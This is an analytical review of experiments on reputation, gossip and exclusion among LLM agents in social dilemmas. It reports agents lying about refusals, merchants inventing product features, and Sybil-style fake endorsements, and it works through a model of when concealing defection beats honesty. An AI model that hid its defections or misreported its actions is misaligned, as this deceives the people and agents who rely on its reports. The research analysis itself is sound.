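The simplest kind of reputation is a score that goes up when an agent helps and down when it refuses. Researchers call this image scoring, and it penalises Kate for excluding Max. A more discerning norm also considers whom the agent helped or refused. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried several norms on 500 agents trained with Q-learning. Random pairs played a single prisoner's dilemma, and a central system then labelled each player good or bad according to the norm:

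| Norm | Refuses a bad partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Helps a good partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Defection |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Defection |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |

The agents learned to cooperate only under the two norms that let them refuse to help a bad partner without losing their good reputation. Under the other two, an agent that excluded a defector got a bad reputation itself. Even under the successful norms, cooperation depended on how many agents helped only good partners rather than always defecting. Once enough agents were selective in this way, the rest quickly followed. Stern judging required fewer selective agents than simple standing. These results are preliminary, and Chiva Gil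 found that the choice of learning algorithm also mattered a great deal.

Language-model agents can use gossip instead of reputation labels. An agent can write a message describing what another agent did, to whom and why, and nobody has to design a norm in advance. But the writer can lie, and gossip works only if readers interpret it in much the same way.

### Nine strangers and a public log

Zhu and colleagues tested gossip in a donation game like the one Max and Luke played. Nine agents, all running on the same language model, played 36 rounds. In each round one agent, the donor, could give up 1 point so that another agent received 5. Every pair met once, and each agent was the donor four times and the recipient four times.

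After each round, the recipient wrote a message of up to 150 words about the donor for everyone to read. It had to choose one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. The prompt described the agents as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and included a note that others might act on past messages. It did not instruct them to cooperate or care about their reputations.

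Game theory gives a clear prediction for selfish agents. If everyone helps agents in good standing, an agent that always gives pays 1 point as donor, receives 5 in its next game as recipient, and so on. With a discount factor of γ, this is worth

−1 + 5γ − γ² + 5γ³ − … = (5γ − 1)/(1 − γ²)

An agent that refuses once saves the point but gets no help afterwards, so its future payoff is 0. Giving is therefore best if γ is at least the cost of giving divided by its benefit, which is 1/5 here. Without gossip, nobody else learns about a refusal, so a selfish agent never gives. It also never gives in a game with a known last round, because it has no reason to give in that round, so it has no reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first.

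The researchers ran each condition five times. The table shows how often donors gave, in per cent. In "open-ended" games, the researchers stated in the prompt that the rounds would continue indefinitely, but always stopped after 36. The discount factor was 0.99 except where the table lists another value.

| Model | Open-ended, no gossip | Open-ended, gossip | Open-ended, gossip, γ = 0.1 | Known last round, gossip |
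|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 96 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 24 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 27 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 52 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 4 | 0 |
| *Selfish agent, in theory* | *0* | *0 or 100* | *0* | *0* |

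(With gossip and a high γ, universal refusal is also an equilibrium, which is why the last row allows two answers.)

Two models, o4-mini and DeepSeek in its reasoning mode, behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, giving only when others would hear about a refusal and the models had enough future help to lose. Nobody had trained them in this game, so this is good evidence that a language model can respond to a threatened loss of help the first time it encounters the threat. DeepSeek's stated reason for giving was that refusing would gain it 1 point but later reduce its payoff as a recipient from 5 to 0.

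GPT-4o mini also gave much more when there was gossip, but how much it could lose from the gossip didn't seem to matter. It gave just as readily when the future counted for almost nothing, and nearly as readily when the last round was known in advance.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a difference between reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and chat models, which don't. They conclude that reasoning models follow their incentives, while chat models sometimes cooperate against theirs. The division is less clear than this suggests, because they count Kimi and Qwen as reasoning models but used the "Instruct" versions, which are made to answer directly. DeepSeek is the best comparison because it is the same model in both modes. Its chat mode also refused everyone when there was no gossip or when the game had a known end. Reasoning changed its behaviour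 mainly when γ was 0.1, where giving fell from 27% to 0. DeepSeek, at least, already responded to incentives in chat mode, and reasoning made that response more exact.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported that reasoning models tended to free-ride in public goods games, while some ordinary chat models kept contributing. Zhu and colleagues reply that reasoning models are not inherently less cooperative, and cooperate when their reputation makes it worthwhile. Their results for o4-mini and DeepSeek support this. But this also implies that such agents will defect whenever nobody can report them or they have few future interactions to gain from.

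Agents may also behave differently in a setting that looks less like a textbook game. The researchers built a market with six sellers and six buyers, in which a seller always earned 1 point more from a sale by supplying low quality. Buyers could pay more for a customised product, buy a standard one or refuse to buy. With DeepSeek in reasoning mode, public reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%, and the share of customised purchases from 8% to 95%. With o4-mini, sellers supplied high quality 82% of the time without reviews and 83% with them. In the donation game, the same model had refused to give to any stranger when nobody would hear about it. Something other than the threat of losing customers led its sellers to supply high quality, perhaps the many descriptions of good business in its training data.

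### Defectors and liars

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always refused to give and never wrote a message. As more agents met it and complained, the others gave to it less often. No pair met twice, so this ostracism was based entirely on gossip.

The defector's silence made it easier to exclude, though. In this game, only the recipient reports on the donor, so when Kate refuses to help Max, Max tells everyone. A defector that wrote messages could call each agent that excluded it selfish.

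The researchers' mathematical argument for gossip has a related weakness. Under their proposed strategy, recipients report truthfully whether the donor gave, and nobody ever helps an agent that has a reported refusal. Kate would therefore lose all future help by refusing Max. She would do better to give up 1 point to help him and collect 5 in her next game as recipient. The proof doesn't cover this case. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium if a single reported refusal makes everybody stop helping everybody, but that punishes innocent agents too. As with image scoring, a report that says only "gave" or "refused" doesn't protect agents that exclude defectors for good reason, though a message in ordinary language can explain the reason if its author wants to.

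In another test, two agents always refused to give, praised each other and falsely accused the rest of defecting. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the two liars. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary agents comparing public reports with their own experience and discounting those that didn't fit. A larger coalition of liars would be harder to outweigh.

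Some agents wrote false reports without being told to. One running on Gemini thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. Another, running on Qwen, condemned a donor that had given and advised others not to help it. These reports may have been mistakes, as the agents had no obvious reason to lie.

Agents were less robust when donors could speak for themselves. In this version the donor published its own account of what it had done, and the recipient still reported on it too. The figures are again percentages, for the open-ended game with a γ of 0.99:

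| Model | Donors gave, recipients' reports only | Donors gave, with self-reports | Self-reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 92 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94 | 73 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 71 | 90 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 | 22 | 49 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 | 0 | 36 |

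Cooperation collapsed among the last three models, which often refused to give and then claimed to have given. LLaMA gave 15% of the time and told the truth 15% of the time, so it appears to have lied about almost every refusal. One Qwen agent expected the recipient to contradict it but reasoned that readers might not know whom to believe, especially in the first round, when no agent had a track record.

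Lying didn't help these agents, because their partners were doing the same and almost nobody received any help. But the result shows how easily the threat can stop working. The recipients could still tell everyone the truth, and the only change was that the accused could reply. Some models evidently treated this as a way to escape the consequences, as agents also do in other games.

### Does the message need words?

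Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1, that everyone could see. With no explanation of the digits in the prompt, o4-mini's giving fell from 98% to 20%. It rose to 99% when all the agents were told that 1 was a positive signal and 0 a warning. One o4-mini donor reasoned that a signal without an agreed meaning couldn't bring it any future help. For this model, an unexplained public record of its conduct was not much of a threat.

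GPT-4o mini was again the exception, giving 99% of the time even when the digits were unexplained. Four other models gave less with explained digits than with full messages. Qwen, for example, dropped from 69% to 36%. The researchers take this as evidence that judgements in words make cooperation more reliable. However, Qwen's results with full messages had a standard error of 24 percentage points, so five runs cannot establish a difference of that size. Leaving the digits unexplained had a much clearer effect than replacing full messages with explained digits.

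### When the record has no gossip in it

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a record of past moves and found much less cooperation. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. The prompts called the possible moves A0 and A1 and told each agent to maximise its own points. After every round there was an 80% chance of another.

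In one condition agents kept the same partners. In the reputation conditions they met new ones each round, and saw what these players had done in the last three rounds. One version also showed what those players' earlier partners had done, which agents would need in order to tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates, average payoffs were:

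| Condition | Payoff |
|---|---|
| A single round | 7 |
| Same partners every round | 59 |
| New partners, with their record | 32 |
| New partners, with their record and that of their earlier partners | 23 |

Reputation helped, but only about half as much as meeting the same partners again. Most of the benefit came from a trust game, and reputation brought no improvement in a game about undercutting a rival's price. The extra information about earlier partners didn't help either, although the norms that succeeded among Chiva Gil's learners depend on that kind of information. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly.

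The agents also punished defection more reliably than they rewarded cooperation. They defected between 80% and 100% of the time against players that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with players that had just cooperated than with players that had no record yet. If agents treat a player with a good record worse than a player with no record, players have little reason to build a good record.

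The most puzzling result concerns the future. An agent that fears exclusion because of what it would lose should fear it more when more rounds lie ahead. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. The game's payoffs rise in step with cooperation, so average earnings can be converted into rates of cooperation:

| Chance of another round | Further rounds to expect | Cooperation, partner's record | Cooperation, earlier partners' records too |
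|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 54% | 47% |
| 80% | 4 | 41% | 36% |
| 90% | 9 | 32% | 41% |

With the simpler record, cooperation fell as the chance of another round rose. A player in this game gains 1 point by defecting against a cooperator and loses 1 point in each round of mutual defection that follows, so cooperating can be the better choice if the chance of another round is above roughly 50%, as it is in all three rows. The agents behaved neither like a selfish agent that expected others to punish defection, which would cooperate in every row, nor like an agent with a fear proportional to its possible losses, which would be most careful in the last.

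The evidence against a fear of future loss is inconclusive because it comes from one game with few repetitions, and the version with fuller records shows no steady trend. Longer games also give retaliation more time to spread and lower average cooperation. One defection leads the next partner to defect, which puts a defection on that partner's record too. Agents could therefore start equally cooperative in all three conditions and still produce these averages. Comparing only the first rounds would show whether the prospect of a longer future made them less cooperative.

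The donation game results for o4-mini and DeepSeek contradict this less directly than they seem to, because the change in γ from 0.1 to 0.99 crossed the point at which giving becomes worthwhile, whereas every game in the table above is already past it. The two models may calculate whether giving is worthwhile and act accordingly. That would be a response to exclusion, but it would not grow with the amount at stake, whereas one would expect fear to do so.

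The two experiments also differ in ways that could explain the gap in cooperation. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, every agent in a population ran on the same model, and the agents read records containing words such as "generous" and "exploitation". Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models and showed them records listing moves and points. An agent surrounded by copies of itself has more reason to expect the others to use the same strategy it does. Nobody has yet tested the same models with both kinds of record.

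Tewolde and colleagues' results also complicate the claim that reasoning makes models selfish. In single-round games with no mechanism to support cooperation, all the newer models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most games.

### Cutting ties

In these experiments agents could refuse to cooperate with a partner but couldn't choose whom to meet. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) let agents drop partners altogether. Their twenty agents ran on GPT-4o mini, with prompts that made some public-spirited and others selfish. After each encounter an agent described the other's reputation in words, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to keep a connection. It could also gossip. An agent that heard something bad about a contact could cut the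 tie, but it couldn't form a tie with an agent it had never met.

The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments in which one agent could break a promise to share the proceeds. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These are the rates of cooperation at the end:

| Agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
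|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Snapshots of the network show cooperators forming dense clusters, with disreputable agents left at the edges or cut off completely. Agents might have cooperated because of this apparent ostracism, which cost defectors their partners, or because the software kept prompting them to think about their image. They wrote descriptions of their own reputations, based on how they thought others saw them, and the researchers removed these together with the descriptions of others. In Dong and colleagues' Cyberball experiment, a similar prompt was enough to make agents report distress after exclusion. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the self-descriptions while stopping agents from cutting ties.

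Gossip added very little here, and about 90% of it in the energy-saving game was positive. Ren and colleagues contrast this with people, who are more inclined to talk about bad behaviour. In Feinberg and colleagues' experiment, for instance, participants wrote more about partners who had given little. The agents may have been trained to be polite, but they also had less to complain about, because most of them joined the programme.

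*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* reports a simulation of Feinberg and colleagues' experiment. The researchers started with a simple GPT-4o agent and added prompts until the agents behaved like the human participants. Agents given individual personalities and prompted to think about what their partners were like contributed more when there was gossip, as people did. Unlike people, they did not contribute even more when the group could also exclude someone. They did so only after the researchers added a prompt asking for "the best strategy for maximizing your long-term earnings".

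The human participants did not need this reminder. If GPT-4o had learned from human writing to fear exclusion readily, the rules of the game should have been enough to trigger that fear. The researchers also asked agents how they felt about the situation, but concluded that the strategic question was necessary. This suggests that the agents could work out why exclusion was bad for them but didn't do so unprompted.

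The same paper's other simulation, in which an agent could pay to punish a selfish stranger, produced a similar result for reputation. People trust those who punish in this way more than those who don't. The simulated agents trusted punishers and non-punishers equally until a prompt made them consider what kind of person they were dealing with, and then they sent punishers 22% more money.

Differences between models also persist when strategies can evolve. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a donation game in which they could see how others had recently behaved, and the more successful agents passed their strategies on to the next generation. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude agents also earned more when they could spend resources to punish others, while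 the other two models did not benefit from this option. Zhu and colleagues object that the game had a fixed length, so cooperation was not an equilibrium, and that the results depended on favourable starting conditions. The fixed length makes the finding more interesting here, because selfish calculation about reputation would not explain why Claude agents cooperated, at least if they knew the game would end.

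### Calculation, imitation or helpfulness?

No single explanation fits all these agents. Calculation best explains the behaviour of o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning mode, at least in the donation game. Both changed their behaviour when the threat disappeared and when the future stopped mattering, and o4-mini also did so when the signals lost their meaning. The original prompts explained how to check whether deviating would raise their payoff, but both models still gave 100% of the time after the researchers removed that passage.

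The agents may have remembered an answer instead of working one out. Game theory textbooks include the result that players can cooperate in open-ended games and will defect in games with a known end. An experimenter could check this by reducing the benefit of a donation from 5 points to 1.25, which raises the threshold for γ from 0.2 to 0.8. At a γ of 0.5, an agent that worked out the answer would give when the benefit is 5 and refuse when it is 1.25. An agent that had only learned that reputation supports cooperation in open-ended games would donate in both cases.

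The models' own explanations are of limited use here. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons agents gave for their moves. Agents mostly mentioned their own payoffs and strategic equilibrium, and almost never a wish to conform to social norms. But the prompt told them to maximise their points, so they had good reason to justify themselves in those terms whatever was driving their choices.

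Imitation of human writing better explains behaviour that doesn't depend on the stakes. People who know that others will talk about them usually behave better, and GPT-4o mini may reproduce this pattern regardless of the consequences. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperation they found may come partly from ideas about reputation and punishment that the models learned in training. Even o4-mini may have been following such a pattern when it acted as an honest seller.

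Developers also train chat models to be helpful, and a model might extend this to its partners in a game. That could explain why GPT-4o mini gave in 36% of rounds without gossip, but it doesn't by itself explain why the figure rose to 99% with gossip. Helpfulness can also work against cooperation, because these agents are told to earn points for themselves, and defecting may be the most helpful way to follow that instruction. This might partly explain why newer models defect so consistently in single-round games.

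Removing the instruction to be selfish would show how much it suppresses generosity. If agents then gave to strangers even without gossip, they would not need a threat to make them cooperate. Anagnou and Salge's comparison of a base model with its further-trained versions could then show whether the generosity came from human writing in general or from later training in helpfulness.

A more basic gap in the evidence is that gossip both exposes an agent to criticism and leads others to refuse to help it. Zhu and colleagues removed both effects when they removed gossip, so an agent that wants praise would look the same in their experiment as one that wants to avoid exclusion. An experimenter could separate the two by still publishing the messages but having a program choose at random who receives help, and telling the agents this. An agent concerned about exclusion would then stop giving, because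 others could no longer refuse to help it. GPT-4o mini, which gave 96% of the time in a game with a known end, might well keep giving.

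## When hiding defection beats cooperating

When donors in Zhu and colleagues' game could publish their own accounts of what they had done, several models often kept their points and claimed to have given them away, though nobody had told them to lie. Exclusion doesn't rule this out, because an agent can keep its place in a group by only appearing to cooperate.

The argument rests on three premises. Agents decide whom to exclude based on what they believe others did, and those beliefs may be mistaken. An agent can change what others believe about it without changing its conduct. It sometimes gives up less by doing this than by cooperating. When all three premises hold, an agent that hides its defections does better than one that cooperates, so training that rewards agents for their results will favour hiding.

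### How harsh would the threat have to be?

Suppose that defecting once gains an agent 2 points. If it defects openly, the others find out and exclude it with probability 0.8. It can also spend 0.5 points on concealment, perhaps by doctoring a record, which cuts that probability to 0.1. Exclusion costs it L points of future earnings. Compared with an honest agent, whose payoff is set at 0, it can expect:

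- 2 − 0.8L from open defection
- 1.5 − 0.1L from hidden defection

| Cost of exclusion (L) | Open defection | Hidden defection | Honesty | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.45 | 0 | Open defection |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0 | Hidden defection |
| 5 | −2 | 1 | 0 | Hidden defection |
| 10 | −6 | 0.5 | 0 | Hidden defection |
| 20 | −14 | −0.5 | 0 | Honesty |

Hidden defection is the best choice when L is between about 0.7 and 15. If the agent could not hide, honesty would be the best choice once L reached 2.5, so the option of hiding makes the threat needed for honesty six times as large.

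If a group slowly makes exclusion harsher, its defectors will start hiding their defection long before any of them cooperate. The agents all defect both at an L of 0.5 and at an L of 5, but the share of defections that others notice falls from 80% to 10%. The group is slightly worse off at the higher L, because each agent also loses half a point to concealment. Someone who counted only reported defections would see them fall by seven-eighths and conclude that the threat was working.

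An L of 15 is large. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and no outside option loses 9 points if the others exclude it permanently. It would need a discount factor of about 0.94 to lose 15.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let g be the gain from defecting, k the cost of concealment, q the chance that the others detect an open defection and h the chance that they detect a hidden one. Hiding is best when

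k/(q − h) < L < (g − k)/h

and some value of L satisfies this whenever k is less than g(1 − h/q). In the example that limit is 1.75 points, so hiding can pay even when it uses up most of what the agent gains by defecting.

### Testing the premises

The first premise holds whenever the agents doing the excluding did not see the defection themselves. It matters less between two partners who can each see what the other did. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) reports that deceptive agents died out in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperator could stop cooperating with a particular partner. They prospered in a public goods game, where nobody could stop a free rider from benefiting. The researchers assigned the agents honest or deceptive personas, so the comparison does not show what leads an agent to deceive.

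Online shopping offers a simple test of the second premise. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*) showed four language models two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. When the false listing contained just one invented feature, the model fooled least often still preferred it 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred it at least 95% of the time.

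The third premise depends on how much an agent must give up to deceive others. *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016) reports an experiment on deception with 140 students. Groups of twenty played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, without knowing when the game would end. Each player made the same move towards every neighbour. Mutual cooperation earned 7 points each, a lone defector earned 10, and all other outcomes earned nothing. Players could not see each other's individual moves, only how many of a person's last five had been cooperative. They could use that count to decide whether to cut a link or turn down a new one. In one version, a player could spend 4 points to raise their own count by one for a single round.

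The option to buy points for a false score hardly changed how much people cooperated overall. But about 40% of the players who had this option used it regularly, and they cooperated less than the rest. They usually displayed a score of about three out of five, which was enough to pass as an ordinary player. Even after paying for the points, they earned more than the honest players, and inequality rose (the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, went from 0.27 to 0.37).

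Very few players bought anything in an earlier session with a price of 9 points, and the payoffs suggest that raising their score honestly was cheaper. A player can honestly raise their score by one by cooperating once more in every five rounds, and cooperating costs 3 points for every neighbour who also cooperates. With n cooperating neighbours, the increase therefore costs 3n/5 points a round. Faking it is cheaper at 4 points only for a player with at least seven such neighbours, and at 9 points only for a player with more than fifteen.

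The cheaters had more links than other players. Their false scores probably helped them get those links, but well-connected players also had more reason to cheat, so some of their higher earnings may have come from connections they would have had anyway. The researchers varied whether players could fake a score but kept the threat of losing links in place throughout. Still, a false score was useful only for its effect on current and possible partners, so people very likely paid for one to keep and win partners.

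### Deception without a threat

A language-model agent may deceive others for reasons other than avoiding exclusion. For example, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies the hidden-role game Among Us, whose rules call for deception.

In other experiments, agents deceive without being given a deceptive role. Agents bidding against each other in *Evolving Deception* (2026) deceived at a rate above 0.84 even when their instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive led them to tell more falsehoods but didn't help them win. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Grok and Qwen both contributed little to a common pot, but Grok defected openly and rarely deceived anyone, while Qwen broke 13% of its explicit promises, roughly ten times the rate of any other model.

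In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues asked agents in repeated games to write a private plan, make a public announcement and then choose a move. In the games with the most deception, when agents broke their announcements, they had privately planned to do so over 90% of the time. The same model could be completely honest in one game and deceive almost constantly in another. The groups were fixed, so agents couldn't be expelled for lying.

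The announcement stage may itself encourage planned lies, since an agent has to say something. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, therefore removed it. Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, describes the design in full. Four agents running on GPT-5.4 explored four regions and gathered supplies for a settlement that used up one unit of food and one of water each round. They could send messages or stay silent, and the prompts did not mention deception. In some games every agent's goal was for the settlement to survive. In others every agent wanted to end up with the most resources, and a third set mixed the goals. The researchers ran 50 ten-round games of each kind:

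| | Shared goal | Mixed goals | Competing goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive messages, as a share of those that could be checked | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Rounds in which an agent deceived without planning to | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |
| Rounds in which an agent planned to deceive and did | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Share of those planned rounds with no deceptive message | 61% | 85% | 93% |

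The 28.65% figure for agents with a shared goal, who had no reason to mislead each other, depends on an unusual definition of deception. A program compared each message with a log of what the sender had seen. It counted messages as deceptive if they described something missing from the log, left out events the sender had seen, or used vague words for large amounts. The program therefore counted an agent as fabricating when it accurately passed on a colleague's report about a region it had never visited. Fabrication by this definition rose from 5–15% in the first round to 31–41% in the last. Shi links the rise to dwindling supplies but does not claim to have isolated the cause. Agents also had more reports to pass on as the game continued, which may explain part of the rise.

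The competing agents are more relevant to concealment. They mostly deceived by planning to withhold information and then saying nothing about it. Silence takes almost no effort and leaves no false statement for others to report. In the worked example, if hiding took no effort, it would beat open defection at any L above zero.

All three kinds of group deceived more in private messages than in public ones. Among competing agents, the rates were 44% in private and 16% in public, though they sent only 87 private messages. Shi suggests that the model may have learned from human writing to treat public statements as carrying more accountability. The simulation had no reputation system and the agents could not exclude each other, so it can't show what effect a threat of exclusion would have.

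### Adding a record, then a penalty

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) varied what agents knew about each other's honesty. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini drew on a shared natural resource and could attack their neighbours to steal industrial capacity. Each turn, every agent declared whom it would attack next, if anyone. The researchers counted a lie whenever an agent's next action didn't match its declaration.

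Agents lied in 44% of their declarations when the prompt didn't mention lying and in 65% when it allowed lying. Some of these mismatches between declaration and action were probably changes of plan, because a neighbour's strength could change before the next turn. The higher rate when lying was allowed suggests that others were deliberate. Most lies were empty threats or attacks on a different target from the one declared. Backstabbing, the researchers' term for promising peace and then attacking, made up only 0.4% to 2% of declarations.

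In half of these games, each agent also saw a summary of how truthful its neighbours had been. The summary reduced backstabbing but left the overall rate of lying about the same. If agents had been protecting their records, they should have made fewer empty threats too, because the summary counted any declaration that didn't match the action as untruthful. They may have avoided backstabbing because people regard it as the worst kind of lie. The researchers mention fear of retaliation, learned from training data, as one possible reason backstabbing was rare, but they did not test this. Agents could attack a known liar but not cut ties with one, so the experiment varied reputation, not exclusion.

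The marketplace study by Yang and colleagues did vary the threat. Thirty language-model merchants wrote listings for real products over six rounds. Each merchant saw only some of a product's true features and could invent others to attract buyers. Some misled buyers complained, and so did a few satisfied ones by mistake. Complaints lowered a merchant's star rating, which brought it fewer customers. The penalty was therefore partial exclusion, with buyers gradually ceasing to deal with the merchant.

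The researchers compared merchants whose lies cost them stars with merchants whose rating stayed high whatever they did. They also added short notes to some prompts, because a model might not connect falling sales with its own conduct:

| Do lies lower the rating? | Note in the prompt | Change in invented features |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | (Starting point) |
| No | General advice to reflect | Almost none |
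| Yes | General advice to reflect | Almost none |
| Yes | Advice to watch rating and sales, given after the rating falls | Down by 17 to 62 percentage points |

(The last row is for the version in which merchants kept the advice in memory for later rounds.)

The penalty had almost no effect unless it came with a note about ratings and sales, which didn't mention honesty. Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. But they also report that when the note appeared every round, merchants became more honest even where they lost nothing by lying. The wording of the note may therefore explain most of the effect, with the penalty only determining when merchants saw it.

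Describing the threat in advance had mixed results. When the researchers told merchants to be honest and warned them about the penalty, the share of invented features fell to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama. In another test, merchants were reminded every round that inventing features would lower their ratings and sales. They often wrote about correcting themselves, yet about half of the features they added were still false. By contrast, the reasoning model o4-mini almost completely stopped playing selfishly in the donation game after just reading how gossip worked.

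None of this shows merchants hiding their lies to escape the penalty. The researchers tried to provoke that by telling a merchant to invent just enough to avoid being penalised. It invented far too much, between 47% and 77% of the features it added, and its rating crashed. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may well judge the limit better.

None of these studies tests the central prediction, because none varies both the threat of exclusion and the chance to hide. An experimenter could run one game in four versions, with and without exclusion and with and without a way to falsify the record, and increase the loss from exclusion in steps. If the argument is right, hidden defection will appear when the loss is fairly small and disappear only when it is much larger. The experimenter would need to count what agents did, since the defections that other agents report would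 fall whether agents stopped defecting or hid it.

### New names, false praise and false accusations

A defector can also escape a bad record by returning under a new identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that builds a good reputation, waits until others trust it with enough value, and takes what it can before starting again.

If starting over under a new identity loses the agent 0.2 points in the worked example, L is only 0.2. Open defection then yields 1.84 points and hidden defection 1.48, so the agent has no reason to hide. Agents therefore defect openly when new identities are easy to get, and a group that makes them harder to get may at first only lead agents to hide their defection.

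The owner of many identities can also make them praise each other. This is a form of Sybil attack, which *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) defines as creating many identities to gain influence or evade punishment. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent registers many identities that vouch for one another, so that to anyone who checks, it looks like a popular business with many independent endorsements.

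Manipulation of this kind already happens under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, whose registries have been running on Ethereum since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found it was widespread on all three blockchains it examined. A single review, costing between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents, was enough to fabricate a reputation. According to *AgentValve* (2026), removing the suspect reviewers' ratings left 16%, 78% and 87% of the rated agents on the three blockchains with no ratings.

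False accusations cause a different problem, because they make honesty less rewarding. Suppose the others wrongly exclude an honest agent with probability f. Honesty then pays −fL instead of 0, and beats hidden defection only if

(0.1 − f) × L ≥ 1.5

If f is 0.05, the penalty for exclusion has to be 30 points instead of 15 to make honesty the best choice. If f is 0.1 or more, no penalty is large enough, because an honest agent is at least as likely to be excluded as one that hides its defections. A larger penalty then only makes mistaken exclusions more harmful. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, the two colluding liars combined false accusations with false praise, though the other agents mostly weren't deceived.

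### What the remedies cost

In the worked example, if an excluded agent could always come back, an entry fee alone would have to reach 15 points to deter hidden defection. That is more than seven times what the agent gains by defecting, and honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tying every agent to a verified person or organisation that is accountable for it. Others could then see when several agents have the same owner. This deals with both fresh identities and false praise, but someone has to verify the owners, and owners give up their anonymity. The group must also decide whether one agent's defection should count against every other agent with the same owner.

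Buyers can instead give more weight to reviews from sources they have reason to trust. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers by following payments outwards from businesses that a buyer already trusts. The paper simulates attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see, using 66 million real transactions worth $6.1 million in total. Manipulating the ratings cost an attacker 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method. But an honest newcomer with no payment links to a buyer's network would probably get no useful rating.

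Limiting how much others entrust to an agent reduces what it can gain by defecting. *AgentValve* caps the value that honest agents will risk on a cluster of connected accounts, however many identities the cluster contains. If a cap halved the gain in the worked example from 2 points to 1, honesty would be the best choice whenever L was at least 5. But honest agents could then make large deals only with partners they already had good reason to trust.

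Audits make hidden defections more likely to be exposed. If an audit always finds a hidden defection, auditing one interaction in eighteen would be enough to make honesty the best choice when L is 10. When L is 5, it would take two in nine. A group can therefore use milder exclusion if it audits more often, but the extra audits require more resources.

Forgiveness protects honest agents from false accusations. Yang and colleagues had the platform ignore complaints up to a level slightly above what honest sellers attract by mistake. Honest sellers then kept all their sales, compared with 91% when the platform penalised every complaint.

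A forgiving rule also lets some dishonesty go unpunished. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers and 55% of misled buyers complain, and the platform forgives a complaint rate of up to 7.5%. A seller can then mislead 5% of its buyers without penalty. Yang and colleagues also assume that buyers check a highly rated seller's claims less carefully, so their penalty becomes harsher as a seller's rating rises. A burst of mistaken complaints would therefore hurt the most trusted sellers most.

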